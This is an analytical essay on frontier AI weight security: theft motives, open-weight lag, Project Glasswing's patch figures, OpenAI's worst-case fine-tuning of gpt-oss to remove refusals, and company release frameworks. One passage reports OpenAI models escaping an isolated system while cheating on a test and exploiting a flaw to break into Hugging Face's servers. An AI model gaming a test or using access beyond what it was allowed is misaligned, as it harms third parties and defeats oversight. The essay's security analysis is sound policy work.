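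An employee who steals model weights risks prison and the loss of a very well-paid career. The US Economic Espionage Act sets a maximum sentence of ten years for stealing trade secrets, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. These penalties should deter a thief motivated by money more than one convinced that the public has a right to the model. They deter a thief least if he has already moved to a country that will not extradite him.

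Activists outside the company have the same motives but no inside access. Banerjee doubted that they could break into a leading developer unless AI made attacks much easier. A case from the spring of 2026 suggests that AI has made them somewhat easier. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone according to Anthropic, used Claude through stolen API keys to attack 42 political parties, media organisations, think tanks and related targets, and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist found a new way to take over websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing tool, and built a search engine of stolen personal data to expose people linked to a political movement.

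Political parties and small publishers are much easier to attack than an AI company that expects attacks from foreign intelligence agencies. But the case shows that one motivated person can now do work that used to take a skilled team. Attackers have also become more ambitious since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

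There are few public reports of attempts to steal model weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. It suggested this was because rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through its API without breaking in. But Google's observation covers only groups it knows about and attacks it could detect, and spies would try to hide both themselves and their attacks.

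### What happens if a thief publishes the weights

Publishing the model's weights would make them available to anyone who could not have stolen them. Many home internet connections reach 100 megabits per second, and at that speed a 1.4-terabyte file takes about 31 hours to download.

The cost of servers would limit this at first by excluding most individuals. Anyone can rent an ordinary open-weight model by the token from a lawful company, but users of a stolen one would have to find their own machines or an unlawful host. Criminals could share the cost, though. A hundred customers paying $350 a month each would cover the rent on two servers. Other people would remove the model's refusals or use it to train smaller models that run on cheaper machines, and Tse and colleagues warn that a single altered copy can spread to many users.

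Publishing the stolen weights would also help developers of open-weight models, who could study the model or use it in training, though reputable developers might be afraid to. Defenders would have access to the model too, but might also hesitate to use it. These benefits would be small in the first few weeks, when attackers could already be using the model and defenders might still be seeking legal advice.

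Angry employees and activists are the thieves most likely to publish a stolen model, but they are not the most capable of stealing one. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop such an employee, and it costs far less than the measures against leading states. If the main worry is misuse by criminals and terrorists, the argument against costly security mostly doesn't apply to SL3, even for a model that open-weight models will match in six months. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends much more on what states could do with the best unreleased models.

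The division is not absolute, because states lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the American NSA. The American and British governments say North Korean hackers then used one of these tools in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals and hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. A stolen model on a spy agency's servers could leak in the same way, and the agency might guard it less carefully than the developer did.

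## What a few months of exclusive access are worth

A lead of a few months could be worth a lot to the people a thief would attack, even if it is worth little to the thief. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can limit who uses it, and defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses. So the fifth premise of the argument against costly security, that a lead of months is worth little, depends partly on how much defenders can do in that time.

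### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time between a dangerous capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. AISI describes it as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed systems. Theft can end it early. If the thief publishes the weights, the window closes for everyone. If a spy agency keeps the copy to itself, only the agency's targets lose their time to prepare, but they probably won't know it.

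Suppose defenders need ten months to fix everything a new model could attack, and open-weight models match it after five. Attackers then have its capabilities for five months before the defenders finish. If somebody steals and publishes the weights on the first day, attackers have those capabilities for all ten months, twice as long.

With a lag of 15 months, the defenders would finish with five months to spare, and a theft in the eleventh month would do no harm of this kind. With a lag of five months, they would have no time to spare, so every month lost to theft would add a month of danger. In this sense a short lag makes each month matter more, but it also limits the total damage, since a theft cannot bring the danger forward by more than the lag. If open-weight models were only two weeks behind, the fifth premise would be close to true.

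A month of exclusive access is also worth more when progress is faster. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. A model five months ahead would be about one and a half times as capable at the slower pace and just over twice as capable at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

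Defenders also keep an advantage after an ordinary window of exclusive access ends, because they then have newer closed models. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, defenders could already use stronger models to look for whatever attackers might find with it. If someone steals the newest closed model, defenders lose that advantage too.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

The best real example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software instead of selling the model to everyone. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that other developers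 would soon have similar models.

Defenders had about five to seven months before an open-weight model caught up. It was five months if that model was GLM-5.3, due at the end of August, and seven if it was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's June successor.

About 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws and considered 400 of them serious.

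Anthropic itself scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and published running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the figures for May. Anthropic (2026) gave newer ones on the same dashboard two days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
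|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers produced about 530 patches in those five and a half months. At that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining reports. The real backlog is smaller, because Anthropic had forwarded 3,225 of the reports without checking them, and some of those will be wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 unchecked reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced.

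The slow part was the human work of confirming each flaw, reporting it and writing a patch that didn't break anything else. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By October it had found 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). More months with the model would not have helped much without more people to do this work.

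Organisations that fix their own code, without having to persuade a busy volunteer to act, were faster. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Critics have drawn harsher conclusions. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this number covers only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every patch that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. The larger number is the better measure of how much safer the software became. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Neither count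 includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in its own products.

This secrecy makes the project hard to judge. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to wait, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and it promised more detail once users had installed the patches. Until then, the strongest claims about what the partners achieved come from Anthropic and from companies that it let use the model for free.

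VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the work succeeded, since its purpose is to find flaws before attackers do. For most of those seven months, attackers also had no freely available model that could do what Mythos Preview did, so the number does not show what would have happened if a thief had published the model in April.

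### How large the jump was

If Mythos Preview had been only slightly better than public models, limiting access to it would have achieved little. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and separated two skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in software, and the second is building an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to take control of a program or crash it.

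Epoch found a large jump in the ability to build exploits. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These estimates measure how unusual the models were for their release dates, not how long open-weight models would take to match them.

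The jump in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

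This makes the window look less valuable for finding flaws, since defenders could have done much of the searching with models already on sale, and more valuable for keeping Mythos Preview from attackers. Attackers would have gained more from its new skill at building exploits, because many of them can find flaws, or read about them, but struggle to turn them into reliable attacks. Keeping the weights safe therefore mattered mainly for denying attackers that skill while many known flaws had no patch.

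The risk from a stolen model would have grown with that backlog. Anthropic's reports told maintainers about thousands of flaws, and attackers could use each one until somebody fixed it. Others may find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and warns that somebody else is more likely to find a flaw the longer it goes unfixed. Anthropic has since decided to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)). The change takes effect in 2027, and *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) gives the growing chance of rediscovery as the reason. If Anthropic thinks two months make that much difference to a single flaw, it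 should also consider five months with a whole model important.

### The lag as a countdown

Faisal reports that in December AISI described the lag between closed and open-weight models as "advance notice" of when frontier abilities would be available without a closed developer's protections. AISI expected open-weight models to gain the abilities of that month's best closed models during 2027. It advises using the time to put basic security measures in place. Anthropic gives similar advice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed logs. These measures help against many attacks even if a patch arrives late.

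AISI's best-secured network held out against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is some evidence that such preparation works. But the network fell to GPT-6 Astra, so an organisation that prepared well for June's models would have to prepare again for the autumn's.

One objection is that the period of exclusive access is already too short to be useful. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That view was right in the long run but slightly early, since no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview until August. Calling for action in June also made sense only if there was still time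 to act.

A better objection is that notice alone changes little. Maintainers had enough time in the seven months after April to produce many more patches than they did, and advance notice doesn't help a project with no staff. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches to users. Four months later, the experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered fixing flaws the main bottleneck.

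### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is less worried about the approaching deadline. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he says he is neutral about open-weight AI. The best closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones, and he argues that if their developers learn to make them safe, those models will have six months to warn people about a dangerous open-weight model and help them prepare. He applies this argument to AI systems acting against people, and relies on politics to deal with human misuse.

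Alexander thinks the public hates to pay for prevention but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first disaster. He would therefore spend political effort on prevention only where waiting for a small disaster would be too late. A superintelligent AI planning to seize power would be such a case, because it would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't put hacking in this category, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

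He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attempts have killed nobody, and AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He expects a small attack to come first and cause a panic and a ban. He also gives the best argument against this, that attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small attack before a large one. He thinks AI would more likely make attempts both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking would alarm people anyway.

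How convincing this is depends on how fast AI makes such attacks more effective and how often people attempt them. If AI doubled their effectiveness every five months, going from twice as effective to about a thousand times as effective would take nine doublings, or nearly four years. If attempts came at random, once every two years on average, there would be about a 15% chance of no warning in that time. If they came once a decade, the chance would be 69%. These rates are invented, but they show that Alexander's answer could be right for hacking, which happens every day, and wrong for bioterrorism.

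Under his plan, governments could also do little about models that are already public. A ban could stop the next release, but the model that caused the disaster would remain available.

Alexander's argument is about open release, but it is also a good reason to protect closed weights from theft. The six months of warning exist only if closed developers keep their best models to themselves. His hope for a small disaster first also assumes that attackers get better tools gradually, as each new open-weight model comes out. Stealing a closed model could give them several months of progress in one day, and stealing an unreleased one could give them even more.

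### Lambert's objection to a general alarm

In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people were already warning that the world's software would not be ready for an open-weight equivalent. Nathan Lambert responded that same week in Interconnects with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argues that they merged two separate issues, assuming that the gap between open and closed models would stay the same and turning a worry about one skill into a case against open-weight models in general. He recalls that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 passed.

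Lambert considers a delay between closed and open models "a total blessing", because it gives people time to study a new ability and still lets open models flourish. He put that delay at six to 18 months. He also doubted that many people could run a model like Mythos Preview, which he guessed might have eight trillion parameters and need about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. A model that expensive to run would help the best attackers but not everyone with an internet connection.

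The point about cost is weaker now because Kimi K3.1 Pro is much smaller than Lambert's guess at the size of Mythos Preview, and attackers can rent it cheaply by the token. A criminal doesn't need a model as large as the original if a smaller one can do the same job a few months later.

His main point has held up better. Lambert wanted measures aimed at particular skills, and thought that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them while other countries carried on. Moonshot later tried such a measure by filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but it had little effect. Lambert also argued that open models close to the threshold help outsiders judge the danger, and that the world should not rely on one private company to decide how safe its essential software is. The disputes over Glasswing's numbers support him on this.

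Lambert was open about what would change his mind. He conceded that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights became morally doubtful, and wanted to know how much people could repair with months of private access to a model capable of it, and "What will never get fixed?" Glasswing's partial answer to the first question, for open-source software, is not reassuring so far. The second is still unanswered. Neither question depends on whether open-weight models are good in general, so one can agree with Lambert about a ban and still think that closed developers should guard a model like Mythos Preview carefully.

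### Patches and vaccines

A software patch protects only the users who install it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, two months before the attack, reportedly after the NSA had warned it about the stolen tool. The attack still hit the many computers without the patch, but the warning was valuable because everyone who had installed the patch was protected. A developer that quickly notices the theft of its weights could likewise warn defenders that they have little time left to patch their systems.

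Some software takes far longer than two months to update. A hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve a change to a scanner, and the company that made an old factory controller may no longer exist. Disconnecting these systems from the internet during the window may be more practical than waiting for a patch.

Biological defences are slower still. The first COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but the first authorisation in Britain came nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Making and giving out enough doses took much longer. Scientists had also studied related viruses for years and knew which virus they were fighting. Unlike a programmer patching a particular flaw, they can't prepare a vaccine in advance for an unknown virus.

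If software defences take ten months and biological ones take five years, a five-month window covers half the time needed for software defences and a twelfth of the time needed for biological ones. In the earlier example, theft on the first day doubled the period of danger from five months to ten. With biological defences, the period would grow from 55 months to 60, or only 9%. Five more months of exposure to a possible pandemic could still be far worse than five more months of hacking. But protecting the weights would only postpone most of the danger, so it is a poor substitute for starting on the defences before any model has the ability.

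A few biological measures can be carried out within months. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks for dangerous sequences, and governments could buy masks and other protective equipment. These measures deserve priority if a closed developer finds that its model could help someone make a pathogen.

### How to tell whether the time was well spent

An unpatched flaw that more people know about can be worse than an undiscovered one, so the share of serious, confirmed flaws for which most users have installed a patch by the time an open-weight model catches up is a better measure of success than the number of flaws found. Nobody has published that share for Glasswing. Anthropic's 12% is only a rough substitute, since it includes minor and unconfirmed flaws and counts a flaw as patched as soon as the maintainers release a patch.

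Somebody could also test the result directly by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on the versions of Glasswing-covered software that people now use and counting the working attacks it can still build. If it built far fewer than it did against versions from before April, the preparation would have worked. A comparison with similar software outside the project would help separate Glasswing's effect from that year's general improvement in security. If both groups had improved equally, exclusive access to Mythos Preview probably contributed little beyond what defenders could do with models already on sale.

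## Developers that publish some weights and guard others

Some companies that guard their best weights also publish the weights of other models. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which is nearly as good as o4-mini, a closed model it was selling at the time. A company that does this seems to have a weak case for saying that the theft of its best model would do grave harm.

The charge is most serious if it applies to the company's reasoning as well as its behaviour. OpenAI justified the release partly by showing that people could already download models about as dangerous. If publishing a model adds little danger because similar ones are free, then stealing a model also adds little danger when free ones are nearly as good. A company that uses marginal risk to justify publishing a model has to apply the same test when it asks for protection from spies.

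Developers that publish some weights and guard others can defend doing both on the grounds that the models differ in capability. This defense holds if the guarded model can do something dangerous that the published one can't do even after hostile fine-tuning, and if nobody else has published a model that can. It fails if neither model is dangerous, because a theft would then hurt the company and hardly anyone else. It also fails if both are equally dangerous, because a thief could download the published one instead.

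### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers had usually estimated the harm from an open release by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests, although fine-tuning can remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published it. They imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

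They first used an extra round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general ability. They then made one version for biology and one for hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web while reasoning, and gave it expert training data that included laboratory instructions into which o3, a stronger closed model, had inserted mistakes. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

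The biology version beat o3 by one point on questions about practical know-how but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's three other tests. (The 1.2-point deficit that Zhang reports may be for the model without the extra training.) It did about as well as o3 on average on four more tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

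Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, all open-weight models. The biology version was generally the best of the four, but on most tests at least one of the other three came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. They did not fine-tune those three or give them the same tools, so gpt-oss probably added even less to what open-weight models could already do than these scores suggest.

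The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. It still scored below o3, and no model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. It mostly failed by wasting time, misusing its tools or stopping too early, problems that would hurt its performance on any long task.

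OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two main reasons for releasing the weights. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices real help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the testing, and OpenAI acted on half of them, including nine of the twelve the reviewers marked most urgent.

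These results undermine any claim that OpenAI had to guard o3 to protect the public. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High as well, so a thief would have gained little dangerous ability from it beyond what gpt-oss offered. The claim was more convincing for ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that OpenAI released in July 2025 and treated as High in biology. But Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their closed comparison, so their results don't show how far gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

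### The gap since gpt-oss

OpenAI's closed models have since become far more dangerous than gpt-oss. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Releasing the gpt-oss weights therefore doesn't commit OpenAI to guarding Astra's weights loosely.

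But a thief can also use open-weight models from other developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a small, well-maintained network in AISI's tests, so gpt-oss is no longer the right comparison. The reply now depends on the gap between Astra and the best open-weight model from any developer.

That gap varies enormously by task. Amazon (2026) published the following scores, in per cent, when it released its open-weight model Ergo.

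| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 63.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65.2 (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
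| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, and its private tests may favor Ergo. None of the tests measures hacking or biology. Still, the open-weight models match the closed ones on DeepSWE, while the best closed model succeeds three and a half times as often on the longest tasks. Skill at coding would therefore be a weak reason for a developer to guard a model. The ability to work alone for a long time would be a much better reason, because an attacker needs it to carry out a whole intrusion.

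### Release practices in late 2026

Meta has changed course twice on open weights. It was a leading advocate of them until 2025, when it delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable models closed, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). It returned to large open releases on 15 October 2026 with the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework.

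Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but withheld those of a stronger model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for not opening the company's most advanced technology. Security is a doubtful reason, because Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November, 11 points less than the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Muse Wonder, or the more capable Muse Wonder Full, is unusually good at something dangerous, a thief would gain more by downloading Kimi. Although Meta keeps its own most powerful models closed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep theirs secret.

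Google sells access to Gemini and publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models that it builds with Gemini research and technology. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model the company developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon says customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data.

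Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the strongest models they are known to have, and their precautions go no further than filtering some training data or delaying the weights by two weeks. The charge of inconsistency hardly applies to them, because they don't claim that a stolen copy would endanger the public. It doesn't apply to Anthropic either, because Anthropic publishes no frontier weights. Its critics instead accuse it of using safety to protect its business.

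### The open letter of July 2026

That accusation spread in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a jointly signed open letter dated 24 July, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

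Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon also signed, and the list had more than 270 names when Microsoft closed it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

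The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine. They also say that relying only on closed models is not safe either, because such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

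An incident that month supported part of this argument. OpenAI's models broke out of the company's isolated system while trying to cheat on a test, then used an unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open-weight models on its own machines.

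If thieves can steal closed weights, as the letter points out, society should not depend entirely on keeping them secret, and developers should protect them better. Signing the letter does not oblige OpenAI or Google to publish everything. The letter opposes a ban on open weights, and a company can hold that view while keeping a particular model closed. The company would be inconsistent only if it also claimed that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, because it would then have little basis for objecting if a thief published Astra.

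In a separate statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign governments. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

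Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology he expected them to help attackers more, because an attacker with a capable enough model might work quickly while a defence takes years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

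Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. They developed them sooner. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell to everyone, and by November anyone could download a model as good as its successor. By Anthropic's standard, the best open-weight models are no longer clearly a public good. A compulsory test amounts to a ban on any model that fails it, unless the developer can publish anyway.

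### How each release raises the baseline

OpenAI's second reason for publishing gpt-oss, that it would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do, depended on which other models were available at the time. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Partway through the testing, other developers published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. The comparison with these two models confirmed that gpt-oss would not be a significant advance. If they had come out a few months later, releasing gpt-oss might have looked riskier.

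Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, the next developer could include it in the baseline for its own release. If each new open-weight model were three points better than the last on a test of dangerous ability, and the test could reliably detect only differences of at least five points, every developer could honestly report that its release made no significant difference. Yet after ten releases, open-weight models would be 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their own results had margins of error several points wide. They also warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical capability without any obvious jump.

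The argument from marginal risk can still be correct for a single developer. If Kimi K2 is already free and just as dangerous, withholding gpt-oss protects almost nobody. But every developer can make this argument, and together they produce a result that none of them would have chosen alone. Zhang adds that developers struggle to agree on what to compare a new model with.

One partial solution is to compare each new model with a fixed older one as well as with the latest. Another is to set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did when it asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach its High capability threshold. But a limit binds only the developers who adopt it, and some of their safety policies allow them to take rivals' releases into account.

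Theft could speed up this process. If a thief published a closed model's weights, the baseline would rise by several months of progress at once, and every open-weight developer could truthfully say that a similar model was already available.

The reply to the charge of inconsistency also holds only for a limited time, because open-weight models keep improving. A model worth guarding for the public's sake in December may not be by the following summer, once open-weight models can do the same things. A developer that cared only about public danger would then relax its security for the old model or publish it, so one that keeps spending heavily to guard it probably has other reasons.

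### Commercial motives

Those reasons are often commercial. A company's position on open weights is fairly easy to predict from what it sells, as Axios noted when the letter came out. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more models need them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has, and free alternatives could reduce their profits. Both were preparing to go public at the time.

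Anyone can download Amazon's Ergo model, but Amazon can still profit from it by renting out computing power. According to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026), Ergo's fastest mode runs on Amazon's own chips and produces 2,200 tokens a second, more than five times as fast as Amazon's standard service. Meta lets many developers use Muse Spark Open for free, but the licence limits commercial use.

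OpenAI fits this pattern less neatly, since it signed a letter supporting its free competitors. But it gave up little by signing, and opposing them would have been awkward because it publishes weights itself.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to say that stolen weights are dangerous, and Nvidia has one to say that open weights are safe. These motives do not determine whether either claim is true, but they are a reason to prefer evidence that the companies did not produce, such as AISI's tests.

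An August 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers describes American companies as converging on a rule of publishing models behind the frontier and closing those at the frontier. It objects to this rule and argues that capable models should be open by default, because otherwise everyone would have to rent essential technology from a few firms. Its claim that the best models gave criminals only "negligible advantages" was plausible at the time but is no longer true of hacking. The commentary also proposed that outside experts test frontier models before release, which is close to what Anthropic asked for a year later.

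### What a published model reveals about a guarded one

A developer might also hesitate to publish weights because they could expose the design of its closed models. OpenAI disclosed much of the design of gpt-oss. The larger model has 36 layers, each with 128 "experts" (groups of parameters), and uses four experts per layer for each token. OpenAI also described its unconventional version of a common activation function, which could not be learned from the weights file alone. It said much less about how it made the model. It did say that the training text ran to trillions of tokens and that the reinforcement learning was similar to o3's.

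gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, while OpenAI hides the full reasoning of closed models such as o3. If similar training produces similar reasoning, rival developers can now study and copy something close to o3's reasoning without false accounts or tricks.

A published model from the same developer could be most useful to a thief as a guide to getting the stolen one running. Outsiders don't know how closely OpenAI's closed models resemble gpt-oss. If they are similar, a thief could start from OpenAI's published code instead of guessing at the missing parts of the design. In the earlier invented example, cutting the set-up time from four months to one made the theft at least two and a half times as valuable.

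Meta may have taken a greater risk of this kind. OpenAI made gpt-oss for open release, but Muse Spark Open is a version of a model that Meta was already offering, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. The release came with software for running the model efficiently and training it further. If Muse Wonder is a larger model of the same design, anyone who stole its weights would already have much of the code needed to use them.

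## Security rules that depend on what rivals have released

Several AI companies' safety frameworks include the kind of comparison that OpenAI made for gpt-oss. These frameworks are voluntary policies that set out which abilities a company considers dangerous and how it will protect models that have them. Some let a company protect a model less if a rival has released a comparable one with weaker protection. A European code of practice goes further and exempts some closed models from its security requirements.

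### What the companies allow themselves

In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, reviewed these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It found thirteen organisations with a framework, at least six of which compared their own models' risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

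The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

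Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its safety advisory group has to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore change a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

| Company | Date of wording | Comparison | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
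| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model without "comparable safeguards" | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied" | The recommended security level |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | A rival passing a danger threshold without equivalent measures | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether the model counts as critical |
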